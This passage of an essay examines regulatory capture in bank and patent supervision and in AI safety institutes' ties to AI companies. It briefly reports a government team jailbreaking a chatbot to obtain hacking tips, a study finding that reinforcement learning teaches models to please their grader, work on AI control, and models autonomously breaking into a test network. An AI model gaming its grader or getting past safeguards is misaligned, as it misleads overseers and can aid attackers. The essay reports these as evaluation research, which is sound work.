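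This counts against the idea that people who switch sides remain loyal to the old one, at least in this setting. But only 54 observations remained for comparison, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Former defence lawyers also know the other side's tactics, which might have offset any sympathy for it. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, and sympathy may matter most when officials decide whether to charge anyone. The SEC does not disclose which investigations it drops, so the researchers checked indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. They found no sign of extra leniency in those cases.

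An article in ProMarket suggests looking for cultural influence in how SEC lawyers treat private lawsuits. SEC lawyers constantly deal with defence lawyers but rarely meet the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors. They may therefore pick up the defence side's hostility to private lawsuits and use their discretion to undercut those suits. The toughness measures would not reveal this, because an SEC lawyer could do it while still winning high damages for the government.

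Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. They worry more about the heads of the agency's divisions, whose earlier careers may have given them cultural biases. A division head can influence far more cases than a trial lawyer can. But there are few division heads, and each serves under a particular chair and president, so the effects of their backgrounds would be even harder to separate from those of politics.

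### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence that hopes of a job make officials lenient comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many are recent graduates who leave after a few years, usually for much higher pay, to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The cover sheet of each letter shows the names of both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

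*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers just over a million patent applications. Within each specialised unit, the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, so examiners can't choose easy ones from a favourite firm. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, which removes the effect of some examiners being more generous than others overall.

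Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, when the average grant rate was 63%). Later inventors cited these patents 21 to 27% less often than others, which suggests many were lower quality. The examiners' grant rate was also about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might equally well have found work.

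Career incentives seem to explain the leniency better than affection does. If an examiner had just come to like the people at one firm, approved more of their applications and later joined them without having planned it, we wouldn't expect leniency toward neighbouring firms too. Nor would we expect the favouritism to vary with the job market, but examiners favoured their future employers by about 16 percentage points on average in years of strong private-sector job growth and by 7.4 points in weak years.

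Tabakovic and Wollmann also recorded where examiners had studied. Those who later joined law firms tended to find work near their old university, and while at the patent office they granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed in government did not favour firms near their old university. If loyalty to the region had been the cause, it should have affected both groups. The finding about those who stayed is one of the few on officials who neither came from an industry nor left for it, and it does not support the idea that officials favour people they feel kinship with. The test is weak, though, because a law firm near an examiner's old university may employ nobody the examiner identifies with.

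In this case, career incentives explain the evidence much better than culture does. That may not hold in banking, because most of these patent examiners came straight from university, with no industry past to feel loyal to, and a patent application doesn't involve years of contact with the same managers. The examiners who left granted patents that were cited 6 to 9% more often overall, so some of the office's better examiners may have been among those who favoured future employers.

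Even here, the boundary between job-seeking and culture is less clear than the table of predictions implies. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a social norm could produce the same pattern as a deal. An examiner may avoid annoying a firm she might soon ask for a job, without thinking of this as a trade. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) similarly argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials can learn what leniency earns them by watching what happened to their predecessors, without the explicit agreement a bribe requires. The motive is still material, because it would disappear if the jobs did, but officials learn about it the way they learn a culture.

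### The systematic review

Researchers who directly study cultural capture also don't agree on what it is. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural Capture Among Regulators*, systematically reviewed 39 publications and found seven descriptions of the idea and ten proposed mechanisms. They grouped these under five headings: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks.

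Cultural capture has been defined as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour, align them with those of the regulated, and marginalise other viewpoints. Under this definition, as in Kwak's account, capture can occur without anyone in the industry intending it. Because the definition requires bias, a researcher using it still needs a way to establish what an unbiased examiner would have decided.

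Closeness and networks resemble Kwak's mechanism of relationships, and homogeneity includes much of what shared training covers. Status, another of Kwak's three mechanisms, has no heading of its own.

Chesterfield and colleagues also propose 33 behavioural indicators for detecting cultural capture. These could make future studies easier to compare, a serious problem now because 39 publications contain seven descriptions of the concept. But behaviour alone won't show whether culture or ambition is the cause. An examiner who avoids arguing with a bank's managers may like them, may want them to hire her, or may just want to avoid trouble. Researchers would need to check whether each indicator also appears in officials who have no prospect of an industry job. Chesterfield and colleagues conclude that the field still has theoretical and methodological problems to resolve.

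### Designing a better test

One approach would be to give real examiners identical case files and change only the details that matter to the rival explanations. Suppose the file describes a bank that proposes a reserve of $40 million but needs $100 million. For half of the examiners, the bank's head of risk went to their university and once worked where they did. For the other half, the head of risk is equally qualified but has no connection with them. Independently of this, the researchers tell half of each group that a permanent ban prevents examiners from joining that bank. This combines the messenger test and the job test described earlier. The average reserve that examiners demand might look like this:

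| | Bank could hire the examiner | Bank could never hire her |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar head of risk | $70 million | $80 million |
| Unfamiliar head of risk | $85 million | $95 million |

Familiarity lowers the demand by $15 million, whether or not a job is possible. The chance of a job lowers it by $10 million, no matter who runs the risk department. The remaining $5 million of the shortfall has some other cause, such as the difficulty of the file.

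The design would also reveal the overlapping motives described earlier. If either influence alone were enough to lower the figure, examiners would demand $95 million when both were absent and $70 million in the other three cases.

To separate sympathy from better knowledge, researchers should include some files on banks for which $40 million really is enough. An examiner who knows the business well would accept the low figure from those banks and reject it from the others, while one who was merely sympathetic would be too ready to accept it from either group.

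Such an experiment needs a fair number of examiners. If their demands for the same file have a standard deviation of σ and the researchers want to detect an effect of size *d*, the total number required is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

With σ at $30 million and *d* at $15 million, a study needs about 126 examiners to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an overlap of the same size between the two influences takes four times as many, or about 500. The 2014 Dutch survey had 254 usable responses from two whole agencies, so researchers would probably need to recruit from several agencies or give each examiner several files.

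Examiners may also behave better in a written exercise than when they face a banker in person. A second approach would avoid this problem by assigning examiners to real banks at random. The agency would record each examiner's earlier employers, university and friendships beforehand, then compare how connected and unconnected examiners judged the same bank. The bank's later losses would help show which examiners had judged it correctly. To account for career incentives, the researchers could focus on examiners close to retirement, or compare examiners' judgements before and after a ban on taking industry jobs.

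Existing studies have parts of this design. The patent study has nearly random assignment and a million decisions, but it measured future jobs much better than personal or cultural ties. The Hoover Institution describes work by the economist Amit Seru that uses the fixed schedule on which American banks rotate between federal and state regulators. Because the schedule is set in advance, a bank's condition doesn't determine who examines it. But the rotation changes the whole agency, including its incentives, so it can't isolate the effect of one examiner's sympathies. The Dutch experiment of 2026 comes closest to the case-file design, since it tested working supervisors and measured how far they identified with the industry. But people who identify strongly with finance may also be keener to work in it, and an experiment would have to vary job prospects separately to distinguish the effect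 of identification from that of career incentives.

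## How AI safety institutes and AI companies share people, training and research

AI safety institutes are too new for studies like these. Most of what outsiders know about their ties to industry comes from staff biographies, official announcements and published papers. These can show how far the two groups overlap, but not whether the overlap makes anyone lenient. Months before Britain founded the first institute, *Both eyes open* (2023) warned that AI regulators and industry staff often have the same qualifications and contacts, and that this can lead to "group-think about what the risks are". The paper did not model or test the idea.

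### Careers

Much of the British institute's scientific leadership came from frontier AI developers, while its directors came from government. The table lists five people who held senior posts there in 2026.

| Official | Post in 2026 | Earlier career | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency | Back to GCHQ |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Starting a nonprofit research organisation |
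| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Led the governance team at OpenAI | Vice-chair of the institute |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Government adviser and start-up founder | In post |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Several government departments | In post |

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that his teams, OpenAI's Reflection Team and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, worked on making AI systems behave as intended. Transformer wrote in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ seemed to confirm the institute's focus on national security.

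De Zoete and Burnikell joined the institute in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors at the end of November. Leung gave up the full-time post in September and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution and the vice-chair's role, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). So both of the former developer staff in the table announced during 2026 that they were leaving their full-time posts, and neither announced a return to a developer. The government doesn't issue press releases about junior testers' job changes, and two people are too few to establish a pattern.

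Much less is public about those junior testers. The AI Security Institute advertises "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford among its technical staff, but doesn't say how many came from each employer or give figures on where people go when they leave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, joined after studying at Harvard. Outsiders can't tell whether a tenth of the testers or half of them had worked for a developer, a difference that would matter to the argument about capture.

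Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty", The Star reports. People on a tour of duty expect it to end, and AI companies are obvious employers for them afterwards. But they also gave up a great deal of money to work for the government, unlike the examiners who hoped to be hired by a bank.

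The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold the stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 people expected it to be worth $900 billion soon. The sale removed the kind of financial interest that material capture depends on.

At the American centre, a past job with an AI developer seems to have been a handicap. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, stepped down as head in April 2026 after less than a week. The Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) says sources told The Washington Post that the Trump administration, which was in dispute with Anthropic, had pushed Burns out because he had worked there. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned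 in July after three months.

The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. On this evidence, politicians are a more pressing threat to its independence than companies are. The lack of published research also makes any closeness to companies harder to study.

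### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The best-documented recent move from the British government to a frontier developer involved a research funder rather than the institute. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Clifford had joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. Stan (2026) reports in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the job covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America and that Clifford planned to keep the ARIA post.

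Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence, and what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked what would stop Anthropic from getting commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from certain decisions.

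The science minister replied on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was not to take part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to be used to the company's advantage. Clifford had resigned on 6 September but was to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During those two months, ARIA could not agree partnerships with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. McDonald did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for such measures, but he asked officials to review how the department handles conflicts.

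Clifford said he was resigning so that the new job would not distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced the decision, and Stan thinks the known facts fit both accounts.

The case is mainly about material interests. ARIA doesn't test AI models, and the safeguards dealt with decisions, information and favours, which conflict-of-interest rules can cover. It is also relevant to cultural capture because it illustrates how small the circle of people in this field is. Within a few years, one person advised a prime minister on AI, chaired a public research funder and represented a frontier developer to governments.

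### Joint research and shared tools

The AI Security Institute announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind under the heading "Deepening our partnership". The agreement expands an existing collaboration. It is a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two organisations intend to do without legally binding them.

The AI Security Institute also describes "close collaborations" with AI companies. It says these give it "privileged access to their development approaches" and let it support the companies' decisions about safety. According to the New York Times report, however, the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their top models. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of information, but a company evidently decides how much to reveal.

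Testing is partly a joint activity. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. When the team finds such a problem, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told the newspaper. A bank examiner who helped a bank repair its loan book might say the same, and Adair Turner worried that this sort of joint problem-solving would replace enforcement. But the institute has no rules to enforce, so cooperation is the main way it can get problems fixed.

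The relationship also has limits. On 9 September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Two weeks later, Politico reported the White House's request that companies hold their models back.

Evaluators outside government write papers with AI developers. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the British evaluator Apollo Research, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which had left out safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted, which suggests that reinforcement learning, the use of rewards to train a model, can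 teach a model to please its grader. In December van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

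Apollo could hardly have done the first study without OpenAI, which owned the intermediate versions of o3. Zingales's colleague similarly needed a payday lender's data. An evaluator that wants to do the next study has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Still, OpenAI took part in a study that exposed a weakness in this way of training models. Both papers are evidence about the research community around the government institutes, but weaker evidence about the institutes themselves.

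Research ideas also pass from the institute to the companies. When the institute began studying AI control, meaning ways to restrain a model that might be working against its operators, no developer had such defences, so the institute's researchers had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun monitoring their models in this way, Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI*.

Evaluators also share tools. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the standard for public bodies, testing firms and developers. One advantage they see is that British firms could then hire from "a talent pool trained on the same stack".

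That would save money, but shared tools, like shared training, could lead teams to make the same mistakes. Suppose three teams test the same model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Now suppose they all use a tool that has a 10% chance of hiding the danger from everyone. If the tool doesn't hide it, each team has a one-in-nine chance of missing it. Each team still misses the danger 20% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2), but all three miss it about 10% of the time. The risk is smaller if the teams write their own tests and share only the software that runs them. Inspect's code is also public, so outsiders can look for faults in it.

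### Conferences, funding and first jobs

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an "organic ecosystem" that has grown around the institute and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It includes Apollo, the company Faculty AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Someone can build a career in AI safety by moving among such groups, AI companies and the government. There seem to be no public figures on how many institute and company staff took the same fellowships or had the same mentors.

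Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms and pay the salaries of many organisers and participants. The companies also fund doctoral students, joint grants and posts that academics hold alongside a university job. Birhane and colleagues quote the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who says the companies "make the water in which AI research swims". These ties are hard to avoid, and the study itself appeared at one of the conferences it names.

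Companies can also help to fund government posts that depend on money from third parties, one expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could reflect industry influence or a better ability to recognise unworkable rules.

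The British institute depends less on company money than many academics do. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and it can give outside researchers over £15 million in grants. The American centre was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026.

The British institute originated in a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast AI was advancing. Irving joined the institute in 2024, a few months after leaving DeepMind, and within days officials asked for help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. Someone with that background can tell whether a promise makes technical sense, but may also take the developers' way of working as the starting point.

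Irving has described having such a blind spot himself. He left DeepMind believing most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute, he calls this "a bad take" and attributes it, "uncharitably", to his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks companies' safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of "cultural preferences, and a dose of groupthink".

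This is first-hand evidence that a person can bring a company's view of the field into a safety institute, and that his view can change once he is there. Irving was writing about where research should happen, and a mistaken view on that question would not necessarily make anyone less rigorous when testing a model.

### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted an early study of how capture might occur in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

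Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and seven named cultural capture through status. Some of the seven meant intellectual status. One said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as "old" and described the engineers who build AI as the only people who understand it. Others meant social status, such as politicians' wish to be seen "with the cool tech CEO".

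Interviewees also mentioned relationships, mostly as an asset of professional lobbyists and one well-connected executive. But none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak thinks bank regulators did with finance. Most didn't believe American AI policy was captured at all.

The seven interviews are modest evidence. Wei and colleagues picked the experts partly through referrals and convenience, and the experts chose from a list that already included status, so they might not have thought of it themselves. They mainly discussed politicians, who may be more easily impressed by a chief executive than a former OpenAI team leader would be. None of the experts saw regulators identifying with the industry, but the British institute was then about three months old, so this is weak evidence about the people who test models now.

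### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues checked 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of industry influence and found 249 instances. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market pressure, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

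None of the 27 mechanisms is called "cultural", and none matches identity or status. Two come close to Buiter's cognitive capture: a government's adoption of the industry's framing, and the treatment of private interests as public ones. Both describe the view an official ends up with, but not how she came to hold it. Private meetings, the revolving door, event sponsorship, and funding for research and education could produce the ties, admiration or shared training that matter to cultural capture, though these four mechanisms can also work through money or information.

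The study is one of the few to count career moves. It found ten prominent revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. The French case was Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral. Six of the ten cases came from the 25 articles about capture and only four from the 75 Reuters reports. The cases are not a count of institute staff, and they can't be used to estimate how often officials move because they include only moves that journalists thought worth reporting.

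The coding was also difficult. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might not reach the same answers. News reports are also a poor source of evidence for cultural capture, because they cover lawsuits and lobbying campaigns but not an examiner's admiration for an engineer. Birhane and colleagues call capture by the AI industry an emergency, but they say their study doesn't measure how much of it occurs.

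### Kwak's five conditions

Kwak lists five conditions that make cultural capture more likely: similarity between officials and people in the industry, social ties between them, the industry's high status, its ability to claim a social purpose, and technical complexity. An agency could meet all five and still judge every company fairly.

The British institute clearly met the condition of similarity while former staff of AI developers held two of its top scientific posts. It still partly meets the condition, because Leung is vice-chair and other senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind work there. The public record offers little on the American centre beyond Burns's few days in charge.

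AI companies can claim a social purpose more easily than banks could. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computer networks, and in September its chief executive urged governments to "pace the frontier". A tester who joined the government to make AI safer will hear people at the company describe the same goal. They may well be sincere, and their conduct may be good evidence of it, but the tester will find it harder to stay detached from a company that seems to be on the same side.

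The industry's wealth and prestige meet the status condition, and the gap between £145,000 and a multimillion-dollar pay package is much wider than the gap between examiners and most bankers was. It is less certain how much this affects the institute. Some of its staff turned down such packages, and it has some prestige of its own as the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos.

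The only social ties on record are professional. Former colleagues work on both sides, the institute has an agreement with Google DeepMind, and outside evaluators write papers with the companies. Finding out how many testers and company researchers are also friends would require surveying both groups.

AI is complex, and many governments lack the knowledge to police it. But the institute's staff can check more for themselves than most regulators can, because they can attack a model and see what it does. They have to rely far more on the company's word about how it trained the model.

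## Does a shared research community make AI safety institutes lenient?

To show that a shared research community makes AI safety institutes lenient, a critic needs four premises:

1. Institute staff share an identity, a sense of whom to admire, and personal ties with developers' staff.
2. Sharing these things makes supervisors lenient.
3. What is true of people who supervise banks is also true of people who test AI models.
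4. The norms that testers and developers share favour developers.

If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The institutes could still be lenient for reasons outside the argument, such as fear of losing access to models.

The public record only partly supports the claim of a shared identity. Some senior staff came from frontier developers, but nobody seems to have published a survey of how institute staff see themselves. A tester who used to work at OpenAI might say "we" about everyone who works on AI safety, including her old colleagues, and still distrust the executives who decide when to release a model. Researchers could adapt the Dutch questionnaire for financial supervisors to ask testers, in separate questions, whether they take criticism of AI companies and criticism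 of AI safety research as a personal insult.

There is better evidence that a shared identity makes supervisors lenient. The 2026 Dutch experiment found this among financial supervisors, and the studies of auditors and ship inspectors suggest the same. But SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were no more lenient than their colleagues, and a strong professional identity weakened the effect in the Dutch studies. It is reasonable to expect testers to be a little lenient on average, but not to assume that any particular tester is.

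### Leniency without penalties

A bank supervisor can be lenient by accepting a reserve that is too low. The British institute does not issue approvals or penalties, so any leniency would have to show up in its research, through what it tests, how hard it tries, which results it treats as dangerous, and what it publishes.

A model that fails a test may succeed with more attempts, so the result depends partly on the tester's effort. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, a tester who makes three attempts will see only failures 73% of the time (0.9³). One who makes thirty attempts will see only failures 4% of the time. Both can report their results truthfully, but a tester who trusts the developer may feel that three attempts are enough.

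The choice of what to test also matters. A tester can measure what a model could help a criminal do, or what it does wrong without being asked. Companies will usually find evidence of unprompted misbehaviour more embarrassing.

Developers currently set some of the most important thresholds themselves. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for cyber capability, and Anthropic has a threshold for how far AI speeds up its own research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated research threshold among the changes to the company's safety policy. A company may have good reasons to update a threshold, for example if the old one was too vague to apply. But an evaluator who checks a company against its own threshold has accepted part of the company's view before measuring anything, as bank regulators did when they adopted value-at-risk.

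A developer may also have a say in the wording of an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews companies' claims about them. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, though METR also ran a few tests of its own.

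Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led to minor changes but changed no conclusions. When an evaluator doesn't disclose this much, readers can't tell whether a company's comments corrected mistakes or softened criticism.

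### From banks to models

A tester's main result is often a count, such as how many times a model broke into a network. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so a friend at the company can't easily persuade her to change the result. A bank examiner who values loans to property developers has much more room for judgement. But testers also need judgement to estimate how dangerous a model would be outside a simulation, and to assess a company's written argument that its models are safe, which is much like a bank examiner's work.

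AI safety institutes may also benefit from reporting bad news. An institute that announces a dangerous capability gets attention and perhaps a bigger budget. An examiner who announces that a bank is weak can start a run on it, and her agency may have to explain why it didn't notice sooner. Institutes therefore have an incentive to be strict, or even alarmist, that bank supervisors mostly lack.

A bank supervisor can demand records, while an AI safety institute depends on the company's consent for access. A bank's losses also eventually expose the supervisor's mistakes, but if a model never causes the harm that testers looked for, nobody learns whether the testers were too lenient or the danger was never there.

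The work of AI testers may become more like that of bank supervisors. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Experts who worked inside an AI company every day would resemble the on-site teams at large American banks, so the evidence about bank supervisors would apply to them more directly. At present that evidence is a fair guide to how testers might judge a company's safety argument, but a poor guide to tests that a model clearly passes or fails.

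### Whose norms?

Many people work on AI safety because they fear what AI might do, so a tester who absorbs their outlook may become stricter. This is a serious objection to the claim that the shared norms favour developers. In their November letter to Burnham, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. Officials who had simply adopted the industry's commercial aims would have had little reason to write that.

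In the earlier example, an examiner raised her strictness from 8 to 8.5 because her profession's norm was stricter than her own judgement. If safety researchers' norm is stricter than a tester's own judgement, the tester's closeness to them protects the public in the same way, provided the researchers are right about the danger.

Critics reply that a worried community can still hold assumptions that suit developers. One is that someone should build frontier models, so the only question is how to make them safe. Another is that possible catastrophes should take priority over the harms AI already causes. In a 2023 editorial in Science, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described a community that grew out of concern about threats to humanity's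 survival. It sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

These assumptions could influence a tester without making her lenient about catastrophes. Suppose she thinks 8 is right for both cyberattacks and copyright, and gives her community's norm the same weight as her own judgement. If that norm is 9 for cyberattacks but 4 for copyright, she will choose 8.5 for cyberattacks and 6 for copyright. An institute full of people like her might never look at copyright. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common patterns in their news articles included violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, which a test of hacking ability wouldn't reveal.

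But a narrow remit may just reflect a division of work. The British institute belongs to a government department, and other regulators already deal with privacy and competition. The risk of catastrophe is also one of the main arguments for slowing or stopping frontier development, which could cost developers far more than a privacy fine. And not everyone in the community accepts that companies should build these models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes stopping the labs among the options.

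Others make the opposite charge, that the safety community has captured government. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The British announcement in November 2026 might seem to support this charge. Burnham received the institute's letter the day before he called for new global guardrails. He told the committee that he had also drawn on conversations with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

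Whether this could be capture depends on who benefits. It could be ordinary capture if leading developers promote the fear that AI is dangerous to get rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If researchers with no commercial stake persuade a prime minister of the same danger, that is persuasion or ideology rather than capture by an industry. The announcement alone isn't enough to tell which happened, because a company might sincerely want rules that also help it.

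The opposite charge, that the safety community has captured governments, fits poorly with what governments have done so far. If it were true, one would expect these governments to have given their testers legal powers by now. Less than a week after Burnham spoke, his business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common kind of industry influence in the articles they studied was the spread of anti-regulation arguments, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

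### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is private, so its work is only indirect evidence about government institutes, but it belongs to the same research community. It has done pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free usage. METR says it is also a partner of the British institute. If close ties reliably made evaluators lenient, METR would be a good place to look for the effect.

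METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical. In May 2026, it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

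In November METR criticised the August report for understating how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. The public version said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A lenient reviewer could easily have excused the public wording because 1.97 is less than 2.

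In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had by 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The same day, METR published a wider study of Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

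Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them, but it warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

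Anthropic made the redactions, so they are not evidence that METR was lenient, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether it was. Someone who saw all the evidence might think METR's estimate too low, too high or about right. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence. If so, the public received a milder account than the evaluators could have given. Mowshowitz also says METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which suggests they were willing to report a result that surprised them.

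### GPT-6 Astra and the British institute

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of whether models could, on their own, find a way into a well-designed network where nobody had planted one. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps built the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

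| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

These results are hard to interpret leniently. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher.

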